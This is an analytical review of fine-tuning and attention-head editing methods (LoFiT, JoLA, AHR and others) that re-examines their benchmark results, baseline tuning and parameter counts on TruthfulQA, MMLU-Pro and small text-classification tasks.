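ITI and LoFiT differ only in which heads they select and how they find the vectors. Yin and colleagues tested enough combinations to separate the effects of the two choices. The table gives MC1 scores with 3% of heads selected.

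| Model | No edit | ITI | Offsets trained on random heads | Offsets trained on ITI's heads | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT beats ITI by 24.7 points. Training offsets on the heads ITI selects beats ITI by 23.7 points, and training them on random heads beats it by 13. The choice of heads matters more here than on CLUTRR, since LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 11.5 points on Llama 2-7B, though by only 2.4 on Llama 2-13B.

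MC1 probably understates ITI's effect. When Li and colleagues applied ITI to LLaMA-7B using 5% of the questions, multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the combined score for truthful and informative written answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%.

### LoFiT, LoRA, RED and LoReFT

For the comparison with other trained methods, LoFiT tunes 10% of heads. Each cell gives MC1, then MC2.

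| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 60.2 / 78.3 | 56.3 / 74.5 | 57.0 / 76.8 |
| LoRA | 60.8 / 78.9 | 52.6 / 71.5 | 56.3 / 75.4 |
| RED | 60.5 / 78.2 | 56.3 / 76.8 | 53.7 / 74.1 |
| LoReFT | 46.8 / 69.5 | 48.6 / 68.8 | 53.2 / 72.9 |

LoFiT and LoRA score within a point of each other on MC1 for Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B. The standard error of a single MC1 score is about 1.7 points, so these are ties. On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT leads by 3.7 points, or about 30 questions. That could be a real difference, but it may come more from difficulty training LoRA than from an advantage of LoFiT. LoRA's tuned learning rate on this model was ten times lower than on the other two, which suggests that it was hard to train there.

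Tuning 10% of heads instead of 3% changes LoFiT's MC1 score by less than two points on every model.

LoReFT did badly throughout, perhaps because it edited only the first and last tokens of the prompt. The other methods also acted on the tokens of the candidate answer, whose probabilities determine the score.

### Written answers

Yin and colleagues also had the two Llama 2 models write their own answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

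| Method | Truthful, 7B | Informative, 7B | Product, 7B | Truthful, 13B | Informative, 13B | Product, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
| ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |
| LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 90.5 | 60.8 |
| RED | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 94.6 | 63.4 |

LoFiT beats ITI by 16.3 points on Llama 2-7B here, a smaller lead than on MC1 but still a large one. LoFiT scores slightly higher than LoRA on both models, and RED scores higher than either method. LoFiT, LoRA and RED are about equally truthful, but RED scores higher because it stays more informative.

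The product is an awkward measure because it multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones instead of counting the answers that are both. In Lin and colleagues' original tests, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions and informative on 63%, a product of 37%, but only 21% of its answers were both. For LoFiT on Llama 2-7B, the share of answers that are both could be anywhere from 54.7% to 67.2%, a range much wider than the gaps between the trained methods.

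The instructions given to GPT-4 also contain a contradiction. "I have no comment" counts as uninformative if the question is "unanswerable, i.e. you know the answer", although the examples that follow make the intention clear.

### Side effects on other questions

For the out-of-domain test, Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B-Chat, a conversational model, on TruthfulQA. They then tested it on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google), and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects).

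| Method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 60.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 | 60.5 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 58.8 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 57.9 |
| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 | 56.9 |

(The untrained model's three scores actually average 59.9, a slip too small to matter.)

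LoFiT matches or slightly exceeds the original model's scores on all three tests. It also has the highest MC1 score, so learning less does not explain why the model kept its other abilities. LoRA loses 3.0 points on TriviaQA but gains 0.7 on MMLU, where it scores half a point higher than LoFiT.

Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT generalizes well because it updates so few parameters, but their own results are hard to reconcile with this. ITI trains none of the model's parameters and does the most damage, and RED does more damage than LoRA while training one-sixteenth as many parameters. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how far each method shifted the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.40 for ITI and only 0.01 for full fine-tuning. The comparison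 is uneven because Li and colleagues mixed web text into the fine-tuning to limit this shift, but it shows that a method can change every weight and barely affect these predictions.

The versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions that Yin and colleagues use are also similar to TruthfulQA. In these versions, built by Li and colleagues, the model has to give a true answer a higher probability than a false one that GPT-4 wrote to sound plausible. Training on TruthfulQA rewards much the same thing. These tests don't show whether the model can still produce the answer by itself. MMLU is less similar to the training task, and LoFiT has no advantage over LoRA on it.

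A bigger problem is that such effects can change direction from one model to another. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the original LLaMA-7B, ITI improved all three benchmarks, by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, it lowered all three. LoFiT's good result comes from one model and one training set, so it could be equally fragile, and transfer results from a much larger experiment on abductive reasoning suggest the opposite. The LoFiT test also leaves out LoReFT and full fine-tuning.

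LoFiT appears to have done this model no measurable harm, but the evidence that it is generally safer than LoRA is weak.

### Do higher scores mean more truthful models?

The best-known criticism of TruthfulQA has limited bearing on LoFiT's results. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice items without seeing the questions. One trick is to pick the odd one out, because several of the false answers are often paraphrases of each other. This trick can't explain LoFiT's gains, because it requires seeing all the options together, and Yin and colleagues score each answer separately. The original MC1 is scored the same way, as *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) points out in reply. Evans and colleagues nevertheless released a version with two options per question, and they stress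 that the benchmark covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness.

A later criticism applies more directly because it concerns the wording of individual answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features, including answer length, hedging and the number of negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy in the two-option version, again without access to the question. According to the project's web page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

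Models can easily learn these cues from the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine models, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the true answer was blunt and the false one hedged. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance, and the one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored only 26.7%. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised that to 45.0%. The test pairs were deliberately adversarial, and the study did not fine-tune the models themselves, so this doesn't prove that LoFiT learned the same cues.

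There are signs that training with LoFiT on TruthfulQA taught the model to qualify or deny claims. Among the tokens that Yin and colleagues' TruthfulQA offsets promote most are "actual", "except", "rare" and "rarely". Asked in one example why snakes stretch out near other animals, the model trained with LoFiT answered that they may do so to warm themselves, "but this is not a common behaviour." The reference answer was that they do it for warmth. LoRA seems to teach a similar habit. Asked for the largest living animal that eats only plants, the 13B model trained with LoRA replied that there are no such species.

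This casts doubt on the absolute gains of every trained method. It might also make TruthfulQA unusually favourable to head offsets, because a fixed vector can easily make hedges and denials more likely whatever the question. Rerunning the comparison on the cleaned pairs would help settle this.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online with their answers, and found across benchmarks that models tend to score higher on such items. Memorization is less of a problem for comparing methods, though, because LoFiT and LoRA start from the same model, which was trained on the same web pages.

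### A newer comparison with LoRA

Few studies compare head edits with LoRA for truthfulness on newer models. The closest is *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The HeadEdit method changes the model's output layer, but one of the paper's baselines, SADI-Head, edits attention heads. Without any training, SADI-Head selects up to eight heads whose outputs differ most between good and bad answers, and multiplies their outputs by a constant at the last token of the prompt. The LoRA baseline is trained with DPO on the same answer pairs, using rank-16 adapters on both the attention and feed-forward matrices.

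The test uses questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA to measure whether a model gives the correct answer when the user challenges it or suggests a wrong one.

| Model | No edit | SADI-Head | HeadEdit | LoRA with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 40.2 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 |

LoRA beats SADI-Head by 6 to 18 points. This isn't evidence against trained head edits, because ITI lost to LoRA on TruthfulQA by similar or larger margins, while LoFiT, which trains vectors of the same form as ITI's, matched LoRA. SADI-Head also acts at only one token, unlike LoFiT.

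Untrained head edits can also do harm. On a separate task about when to call external tools, SADI-Head cut Llama's unnecessary calls from 100% to 5.8%, but it also cut necessary calls from 98.3% to 11.5%. He and colleagues report maths and science scores after the untrained edits but not after LoRA, so their experiments can't show which approach damages general abilities more.

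## JoLA and 26 tasks with 200 training examples each

Lai and colleagues (ICML 2025) introduced JoLA (joint localization and activation editing), which, like LoFiT, edits head outputs with small learned vectors. With 200 training examples per task, JoLA beat LoRA on all 26 tasks with both of the main models. LoFiT scored ten points below LoRA on commonsense questions with a Llama model, and on exam questions it left that model worse than before training. However, the researchers seem to have compared a single configuration of JoLA with an average over several configurations of each rival, and some of those suited LoFiT badly.

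### How JoLA selects heads while it trains them

JoLA attaches two vectors of 128 numbers to every head $i$ in every layer $l$: an offset $a$ and a set of multipliers $m$. Each vector has a gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the vector the model applies:

$$z_t^{(l,i)} \leftarrow \left(1 + g_m^{(l,i)}\, m^{(l,i)}\right) \odot z_t^{(l,i)} + g_a^{(l,i)}\, a^{(l,i)}$$

If both gates are 0, the head's output doesn't change. Unlike LoFiT, JoLA trains multipliers and offsets together, and each head can end up with a multiplier, an offset, both or neither.

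The aim is to close most gates completely, but gradient descent can't minimise the number of open gates directly, because that number changes in jumps. JoLA therefore makes each gate random during training, drawing its value from what is called a Hard-Concrete distribution. The procedure amounts to drawing a random number between 0 and 1, stretching the range slightly past both ends, and cutting off whatever falls outside. Some draws land exactly on 0, some exactly on 1, and the rest in between. A learned parameter for each gate shifts the odds. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with this parameter, so training can reduce it bit by bit:

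$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \left[ P\left(g_a^{(l,i)} \neq 0\right) + P\left(g_m^{(l,i)} \neq 0\right) \right]$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates. LoFiT's L1 penalty grows with the size of the multipliers, whereas JoLA's penalty for an open gate doesn't depend on the size of the vector it controls, so a useful head can have a large edit without a larger penalty.

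After training, JoLA fixes each gate at its expected value and drops the ones close to zero. The gates don't depend on the input, so the final edit is a fixed scaling and a fixed offset, as in RED, but applied only to selected heads.

All gates start open. When Lai and colleagues tracked them on OBQA, a set of school science questions, the probability of a gate being closed rose during training. Scaling gates tend to close more often than offset gates, according to slides from the conference talk, *JoLA* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025).

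### Results on the 26 tasks

The two main models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Eight of the tasks are commonsense datasets, including SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, which were also used to test LoFiT. Another 14 are the subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. In the remaining four, the model writes a sentence containing given words, a restaurant description, a prose version of a set of facts, or a very short summary of an article.

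The table gives average accuracy for the first two groups and BLEU for the writing tasks. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the model's text shares with a reference text.

| Method | Llama, commonsense | Llama, MMLU-Pro | Llama, BLEU | Qwen, commonsense | Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Qwen, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.70 | 40.00 | 12.56 | 78.65 | 37.21 | 14.03 |
| LoRA | 66.58 | 42.07 | 13.27 | 78.28 | 46.22 | 19.46 |
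| ReFT | 65.95 | 40.89 | 12.60 | 72.69 | 47.74 | 16.02 |
| RED | 46.19 | 37.33 | 11.24 | 71.52 | 38.76 | 12.81 |
| LoFiT | 56.19 | 27.76 | 11.88 | 69.93 | 43.13 | 12.31 |
| JoLA | 70.55 | 47.00 | 17.07 | 82.40 | 51.57 | 24.00 |

JoLA's accuracy is four to five points higher than LoRA's. It scores higher than LoRA in all 52 comparisons (26 tasks on two models), with BLEU used for the writing tasks. Chance can't explain that, but a systematic difference in how Lai and colleagues set up the two methods could. They also drew the 200 examples for each task only once, so the scores don't show how much a different draw would change them.

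On commonsense questions, every baseline, including LoRA, scores below Qwen without fine-tuning. Anyone who had checked the fine-tuned models on held-out questions would have kept the original instead of most of them, so the scores can't represent what the methods achieve with ordinary care.

JoLA has a built-in protection against this kind of damage, because closing every gate restores the original model. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, JoLA scores 76.01% with Llama, the same as without fine-tuning, while LoRA drops to 71.36% and LoFiT to 53.96%. JoLA's score is consistent with it having closed nearly all its gates on this task.

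### How much of the gain is answer format

Lai and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. In one of their examples, the Llama model without fine-tuning responds to a science question by listing all four options instead of choosing one, so it gets no credit, even if it could have identified the correct option.

Some scores are therefore far below chance. WinoGrande asks the model to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two options, and the 1B version of Llama scores 2.5% without fine-tuning. JoLA raises this to 49.3%, which is about chance. LoRA raises it to only 29.1%, which means the model still often fails to give a valid answer. On BoolQ, where the answer is true or false, RED scores 9.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. JoLA has the best score in that comparison, 62.2%, but about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "true", so a model that always answered "true" would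 do about as well.

Some of JoLA's gain on MMLU-Pro with Llama may also come from learning the answer format. The gains are concentrated in subjects with a lot of calculation. Accuracy rises from 24% to 46% in physics, from 26% to 43% in engineering, and from 20% to 37% in maths, but falls from 75% to 70% in biology and from 43% to 39% in philosophy. Training on 200 examples seems unlikely to teach a model that much physics, but it might well teach the model to finish with an answer in the required form.

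Learning a format from 200 examples is still useful, and JoLA is evidently good at it. But this may be easy to do with a fixed edit, since every question in a task has the same correct format. The results are weaker evidence that JoLA improves reasoning than that it learns formats.

### Why LoFiT does so much worse than in its own paper

The LoFiT and JoLA papers can be compared fairly directly on three of the commonsense tasks, SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ. In LoFiT's own paper, which used 100 examples and Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trailed LoRA by an average of about a quarter of a point. In JoLA's experiments, which used 200 examples and Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT trailed LoRA by an average of 10.9 points.

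The way the baselines were tuned and reported probably explains much of this. Lai and colleagues found the baselines very sensitive to their settings but considered a separate search for each of 26 tasks impractical, so they ran five preset configurations and reported the average. For LoFiT, they list budgets of 32, 64 and 128 heads and learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005. Yin and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate for each task between 0.005 and 0.02 and reported the result for the chosen setting.

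The head budgets are reasonable, at 3% to 12.5% of the model's 1,024 heads, but the learning rates look too low. The higher rate is the lowest that Yin and colleagues used, and the lower rate is a tenth of that. The list allows six combinations, three at each rate, so any five include at least two at the lower rate.

A low learning rate matters a lot for offsets that start near zero. Adam-type optimizers move each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at every update. With Yin and colleagues' batch size and number of passes, 200 examples give 125 updates. Each number in an offset could therefore move by about 0.06 in total at the lower rate, compared with 2.5 at the top of the original range.

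One of the examples fits this explanation, since LoFiT barely changed the model's output. When describing a restaurant, the Qwen model trained with LoFiT starts with the same 43 words as the untrained model. Both write in a long promotional style, while the reference is a single sentence. LoFiT's BLEU score on this task is 9.2, compared with 8.1 for no training and 23.4 for LoRA.

But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because a model that has barely changed should score about the same as before. With LoFiT, Llama's MMLU-Pro score falls from 40.0% to 27.8%. In physics it scores 7%, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. The average could also hide a few runs that failed completely, since three runs at 40% and two at zero would average 24%. Without the five separate scores, we can't tell whether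 LoFiT did poorly in every run or failed in only one or two.

Lai and colleagues do not appear to have averaged JoLA's scores in this way. They describe the averaging only for baselines, and their appendix gives a single set of values for JoLA, starting at a learning rate of 0.0005. The usage example in *JoLA*, the code package by Lai, Fraser and Titov, also runs one default configuration, with a validation set and early stopping. Lai and colleagues don't say how they chose JoLA's values or whether they also used early stopping for the baselines.

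If JoLA's settings were fixed in advance, the experiment is a fair and practical comparison of how well the methods do on a new task when nobody tunes their settings. JoLA may well do best in that comparison, since it doesn't need the user to set a head budget. The experiment can't show that JoLA beats a well-tuned LoFiT, and it gives little reason to doubt Yin and colleagues' finding that LoFiT and LoRA tied.

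### How well did they tune LoRA?

How Lai and colleagues set up LoRA is less clear. The appendix gives settings for every baseline except LoRA, so its rank, learning rate and choice of matrices are unknown. They refer to an "optimal LoRA configuration" and say that LoRA beats earlier activation edits when its rank is properly tuned. This suggests that they tuned LoRA more carefully than LoFiT, but they also say the five-way average applies to baselines in general.

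The JoLA paper's tests at other model sizes give some indirect evidence. Each cell below shows the scores with no training, with LoRA and with JoLA, in that order. The 8B row comes from the main experiment, and law and physics are MMLU-Pro subjects.

| Llama model | SIQA | WinoGrande | Law | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 23.3 / 31.9 / 37.8 | 2.5 / 29.1 / 49.3 | 9 / 12 / 16 | 3 / 12 / 19 |
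| 3B | 27.3 / 50.1 / 63.1 | 5.1 / 43.3 / 56.7 | 14 / 15 / 20 | 8 / 21 / 32 |
| 8B | 42.8 / 63.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 54.0 / 58.3 | 31 / 36 / 40 | 24 / 44 / 46 |
| 70B | 51.3 / 61.8 / 72.2 | 29.8 / 56.5 / 70.3 | 37 / 42 / 51 | 32 / 38 / 45 |

In the table, JoLA's average lead over LoRA on these four tasks is about 9 points at 1B, 11 at 3B, 3 at 8B and 10 at 70B. The 8B model is the exception, and size explains little of the variation. These results don't really support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more from JoLA because more of their heads are redundant.

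A simpler possibility is that LoRA's settings suited the 8B model and nobody adjusted them for the others. With LoRA, the 70B model does worse than the 8B model on both SIQA and physics, which is surprising for a model almost nine times as large. Lai and colleagues compressed the 70B model's weights to four bits each to fit it in memory, but they did the same for JoLA, whose SIQA score was still six points higher at 70B than at 8B. If so, JoLA's lead at 8B, the smallest of the four, is the most trustworthy.

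On SIQA and WinoGrande, JoLA is well ahead of LoRA with 100 to 1,000 training examples. According to Lai and colleagues, it is level or slightly better with 5,000 to 10,000, and LoRA is modestly ahead with 20,000 to 100,000. In the LoFiT paper, LoFiT's lead over LoRA had already disappeared at 300 examples. Either JoLA's edit is much better than LoFiT's, or the LoRA baseline JoLA was compared with was weaker on small training sets, and the sources don't show which.

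LoRA's advantage on large training sets makes sense if its extra parameters eventually become useful. It's more surprising that JoLA, with so few parameters, keeps up until the training sets get that large. SIQA has only about 33,000 training questions, so the runs with 50,000 or more must have repeated some or added questions from elsewhere.

### Gates, offsets and scaling

Lai and colleagues trained versions of JoLA with and without the gates to measure what the gates contribute. The table lists the scores for Llama-3.1-8B from their poster alongside the LoFiT and RED scores from the main experiment. The last two columns are BLEU scores for describing restaurants and for putting facts into prose.

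| Edit | SIQA | WinoGrande | Law | Physics | Restaurants | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with gates (JoLA) | 66.22 | 58.33 | 40 | 46 | 15.54 | 24.39 |
| Heads, without gates | 55.94 | 55.33 | 36 | 7 | 14.77 | 18.12 |
| LoFiT | 56.37 | 56.10 | 37 | 7 | 14.77 | 18.12 |
| Feed-forward layers, with gates | 52.46 | 52.43 | 36 | 23 | 11.23 | 16.25 |
| Feed-forward layers, without gates | 50.10 | 51.62 | 34 | 20 | 10.31 | 14.45 |
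| RED | 50.46 | 51.84 | 34 | 21 | 10.31 | 14.45 |

The reported scores are higher with gates everywhere, by as much as 39 points in physics. But Lai and colleagues may have treated LoFiT and RED as the ungated versions of their method and reused some of the scores. The ungated head edit has exactly the same score as LoFiT on three of the six tasks and is within one point on the others, and the ungated feed-forward edit matches RED in the same way. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree to two decimal places this often.

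If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. LoFiT also differs from JoLA in other ways: its final model has no multipliers, it chooses its heads in a separate round, and its results in this study are averaged over poor learning rates. The 39 points in physics would then be LoFiT's unexplained failure on MMLU-Pro counted a second time.

A cleaner test compares JoLA with separate gates for the offset and the scaling to JoLA with one shared gate. Separate gates do better in all 12 comparisons across the two models, by 0.6 to 3 points. That is good evidence for separating the gates, but it doesn't show how much JoLA gains from having gates at all.

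Lai and colleagues also replaced JoLA's gates with three head-selection methods from pruning research, which studies how to shrink a network by removing parts of it. On SIQA with Qwen, these methods score between 54.9% and 56.8%, compared with 75.8% for JoLA and 76.6% for the model without fine-tuning. This drop of about 20 points below the model without fine-tuning is much larger than even random heads caused in Yin and colleagues' experiments, so something besides the choice of heads probably went wrong.

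Offsets contributed more than scaling in every test where Lai and colleagues separated the two. They suggest that an offset adjusts the head's output directly while keeping what the model already knows, whereas scaling risks distorting it. The learning rate may also matter, since they give only one for both. A step of 0.01 changes a multiplier by 1% whatever the size of the head's output. The same step in an offset is a big change if the output is small, so a shared rate could leave the multipliers undertrained. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scaling alone can still be useful on small classification tasks.

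### How many parameters JoLA trains

Lai and colleagues give LoFiT's share of the model's parameters as 0.002% in their introduction, 0.0002% in their appendix and 0.0035% in their slides. The first two are defensible because they correspond to different steps of LoFiT. On Llama-3.1-8B, the selection step trains 131,072 multipliers, or 0.0016% of the model, and the largest final budget of 128 heads has 16,384 offset parameters, or 0.0002%. The 0.0035% figure would be about 280,000 parameters, nearly twice as many as LoFiT trains in both steps together.

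The appendix also lists JoLA at 0.0002%, which can only describe the model after most gates have closed. During training, JoLA has two vectors for every head and one learned parameter for each gate:

$$1{,}024 \times (2 \times 128 + 2) = 264{,}192$$

This is 0.0033% of the model, about 16 times the listed share. RED trains 262,144 parameters, almost exactly as many as JoLA does during training, but the same table lists it at 0.0040%. A reader would wrongly conclude that JoLA trains one-twentieth as many parameters as RED.

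JoLA's final share of 0.0002% is plausible but hard to check. It would leave about 125 vectors, enough for both vectors on 62 heads. Lai and colleagues say that most gates close, but they don't report how many stay open on each task.

The share of parameters listed for LoRA, 0.826%, is the same as in the commonsense benchmark for Llama 2-7B, a smaller model with differently shaped matrices, and may come from that earlier work. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, LoRA trains roughly 200 times as many parameters as JoLA does with every gate open, so the claim that JoLA is much smaller than LoRA still holds.

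JoLA starts with far more parameters than LoFiT's final model has, yet it does better with 200 examples. This makes it harder to explain LoFiT's good results on small datasets by its low parameter count. Lai and colleagues would attribute JoLA's results to its gates, which limit how many heads can keep their edits.

### Tuned baselines in later work

There may be no published rerun of JoLA against carefully tuned versions of LoRA and LoFiT. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes JoLA as an enhancement of LoFiT, but combines its own head-selection method with LoFiT rather than with JoLA. The researchers focus on which heads to edit, and they suspect that LoFiT's selection may not be robust.

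Work on related methods gives good reason for such a rerun. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten LoRA-family methods under a single protocol with a thorough search of settings. Ordinary LoRA often matched or beat its supposed improvements, and the study concludes that badly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress. JoLA's evaluation has the same weakness, although the study didn't test head edits.

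*A Better Start for Language Models* (2026) is closer to JoLA's setting because it compares LoRA with a small learned offset on a few hundred documents, though the offset is of a different kind from JoLA's. According to the paper, an undertuned LoRA overfits so few documents and makes the offset look better than it is. The paper therefore tests three learning rates for LoRA at each rank, stops training early when validation results worsen, and reports the best configuration. The offset achieved about 75% of the tuned LoRA's improvement with 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

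JoLA might do better than that against a tuned LoRA, since it can scale as well as shift and acts in many layers. But tuning could erase a four-point lead over a LoRA with unknown settings. Testing the same three learning rates, with early stopping for every method, would take little compute on models of this size. Lai and colleagues report that JoLA needs less than two hours on one graphics processor for most tasks.

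## One multiplier per head for text classification with 10 to 100 examples

JoLA both scales and shifts head outputs. Attention Head Reweighting (AHR), which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in July 2026, only scales them, using one number per head. With 10 training examples, AHR classified texts much more accurately than LoRA, and with 100 the two were about equally accurate. But most of the gap at 10 examples comes from a few settings where LoRA training was very unstable. On the newer models, AHR did little better than a model that had the examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

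### What AHR changes

AHR multiplies each head's output by $1 + \beta$ and trains only the $\beta$s. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the head unchanged, −1 switches it off, and 1 doubles its contribution. The multiplier is the same for every input, but its effect can vary because the head's output $z$ depends on the input. If a head pushes the model towards the label "positive" mainly when a review is favourable, a larger multiplier strengthens that push for favourable reviews and has little effect on the rest. A head offset would add the same push to every review. But a multiplier can only scale what a head already outputs, so AHR only works if the model already has heads that are useful for the task.

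On Llama-3.2-1B, AHR trains 512 numbers, while rank-1 LoRA trains 106,496, or 208 times as many. On Qwen3-8B, AHR trains 1,152 and LoRA 479,232, or 416 times as many.

AHR has no selection step and no head budget. Training includes a penalty on the size of the multipliers, normally an L2 penalty, which keeps them small but rarely makes one exactly zero. Almost every head therefore changes a little. Oikarinen and colleagues use an L1 penalty when they want most heads to stay unchanged. They compare the two penalties only on sentiment classification with Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy differs by less than 0.6 points at every training size.

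### Training on prompts that contain examples

A language model can often do a new task without any change to its weights if the prompt contains a few solved examples. This is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning usually doesn't use it and trains the model on one question and answer at a time, but the training prompts can also contain solved examples.

The idea dates from at least 2021, when Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, used it to make models better at in-context learning in general. They trained a model on many tasks at once, then tested whether it could pick up an unfamiliar task from its prompt. Early versions such as *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021) trained the model to predict only the final answer in each prompt. He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, made every answer a training target:

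$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th text and $y_k$ its label. The model predicts the first label after seeing no labeled examples, the second after seeing one, and so on. A single pass over a long prompt gives $n$ training signals instead of one.

Oikarinen and colleagues adapted this method to train on a single task with very little data. They used it with every fine-tuning method they compared, and it raised accuracy by about 10 points. LoRA is therefore a stronger baseline here than it would be with ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the examples in the prompt already make the model fairly accurate, so less of the improvement has to come from training.

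The format may also suit AHR particularly well. If some heads carry information from the examples to the answer, increasing their output is an easy way to improve in-context learning, and AHR can do that with very few parameters.

### Accuracy on six datasets

The comparison covers six classification datasets and four models. The models are GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the more recent Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. SST2 consists of excerpts from film reviews, AG News of news items in four categories, and Emotion of sentences expressing one of six emotions. The other three datasets have two labels each. Web addresses are labelled as phishing links or not in Web, statements as toxic towards a group of people or not in ToxiGen, and prompts as attempts to get around a model's safety training or not in Jailbreak.

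Oikarinen and colleagues drew the training examples at random ten times and chose each method's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the examples and tests on the rest. Besides LoRA, they tested AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that shifts parameters to the matrices where they seem most useful, and IA3, which multiplies keys, values and feed-forward activations by learned vectors. The table gives average accuracy over all models and datasets.

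| Method | 10 examples | 30 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHR | 74.95 | 79.83 | 82.68 |
| LoRA | 68.27 | 77.32 | 83.05 |
| AdaLoRA | 71.22 | 77.47 | 82.70 |
| IA3 | 67.88 | 77.83 | 81.27 |

AHR beats the best of the other methods by 3.7 points with 10 examples and by 2.0 with 30, but it is 0.4 points behind LoRA with 100. Oikarinen and colleagues say that other methods outperform AHR with about 300 or more examples, and they attribute this to the limited kind of change that AHR can make. LoFiT's lead over LoRA also disappeared by 300 examples.

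IA3 also works by scaling, yet it did no better than LoRA with 10 examples, so scaling alone doesn't explain AHR's results. The small number of multipliers or the penalty on their size seems a better explanation.

The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | AHR, 10 examples | LoRA, 10 | AdaLoRA, 10 | AHR, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.0 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
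| AG News | 76.5 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| Emotion | 50.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Web | 79.4 | 66.8 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| ToxiGen | 72.8 | 56.9 | 64.8 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| Jailbreak | 79.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

With 10 examples, AHR leads LoRA by 10 to 16 points on the three security and toxicity tasks, but with 100 examples LoRA is slightly ahead on all three. With 10 examples, AHR trails LoRA by 1.7 points on AG News, and on Emotion it is about level with LoRA and behind AdaLoRA.

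### Why LoRA did so badly with 10 examples

LoRA's low average comes mostly from a few very bad results. Six of the 24 combinations of model and dataset account for 80% of AHR's lead: Web and Jailbreak with GPT2-XL, the same two with Llama-3.2-1B, and Web and ToxiGen with Qwen3-8B. In all six, LoRA's score has a margin of error of more than 8 points. AHR's margin of error is at most 4.6 points across all models, datasets and training sizes.

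The most extreme case is ToxiGen with Qwen3-8B, where LoRA scores 37.8% and AHR scores 82.9%. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%. If the reported margin of 12.2 points is a standard error over the ten draws, LoRA's score is consistent with about half the runs working normally and the rest scoring close to zero, presumably because the model stopped giving either label.

More data does not reliably prevent such failures. On Jailbreak with Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA scores 90.0% with 20 examples, 76.7% with 30 and 92.6% with 50. If LoRA only needed more data, its scores would rise more steadily.

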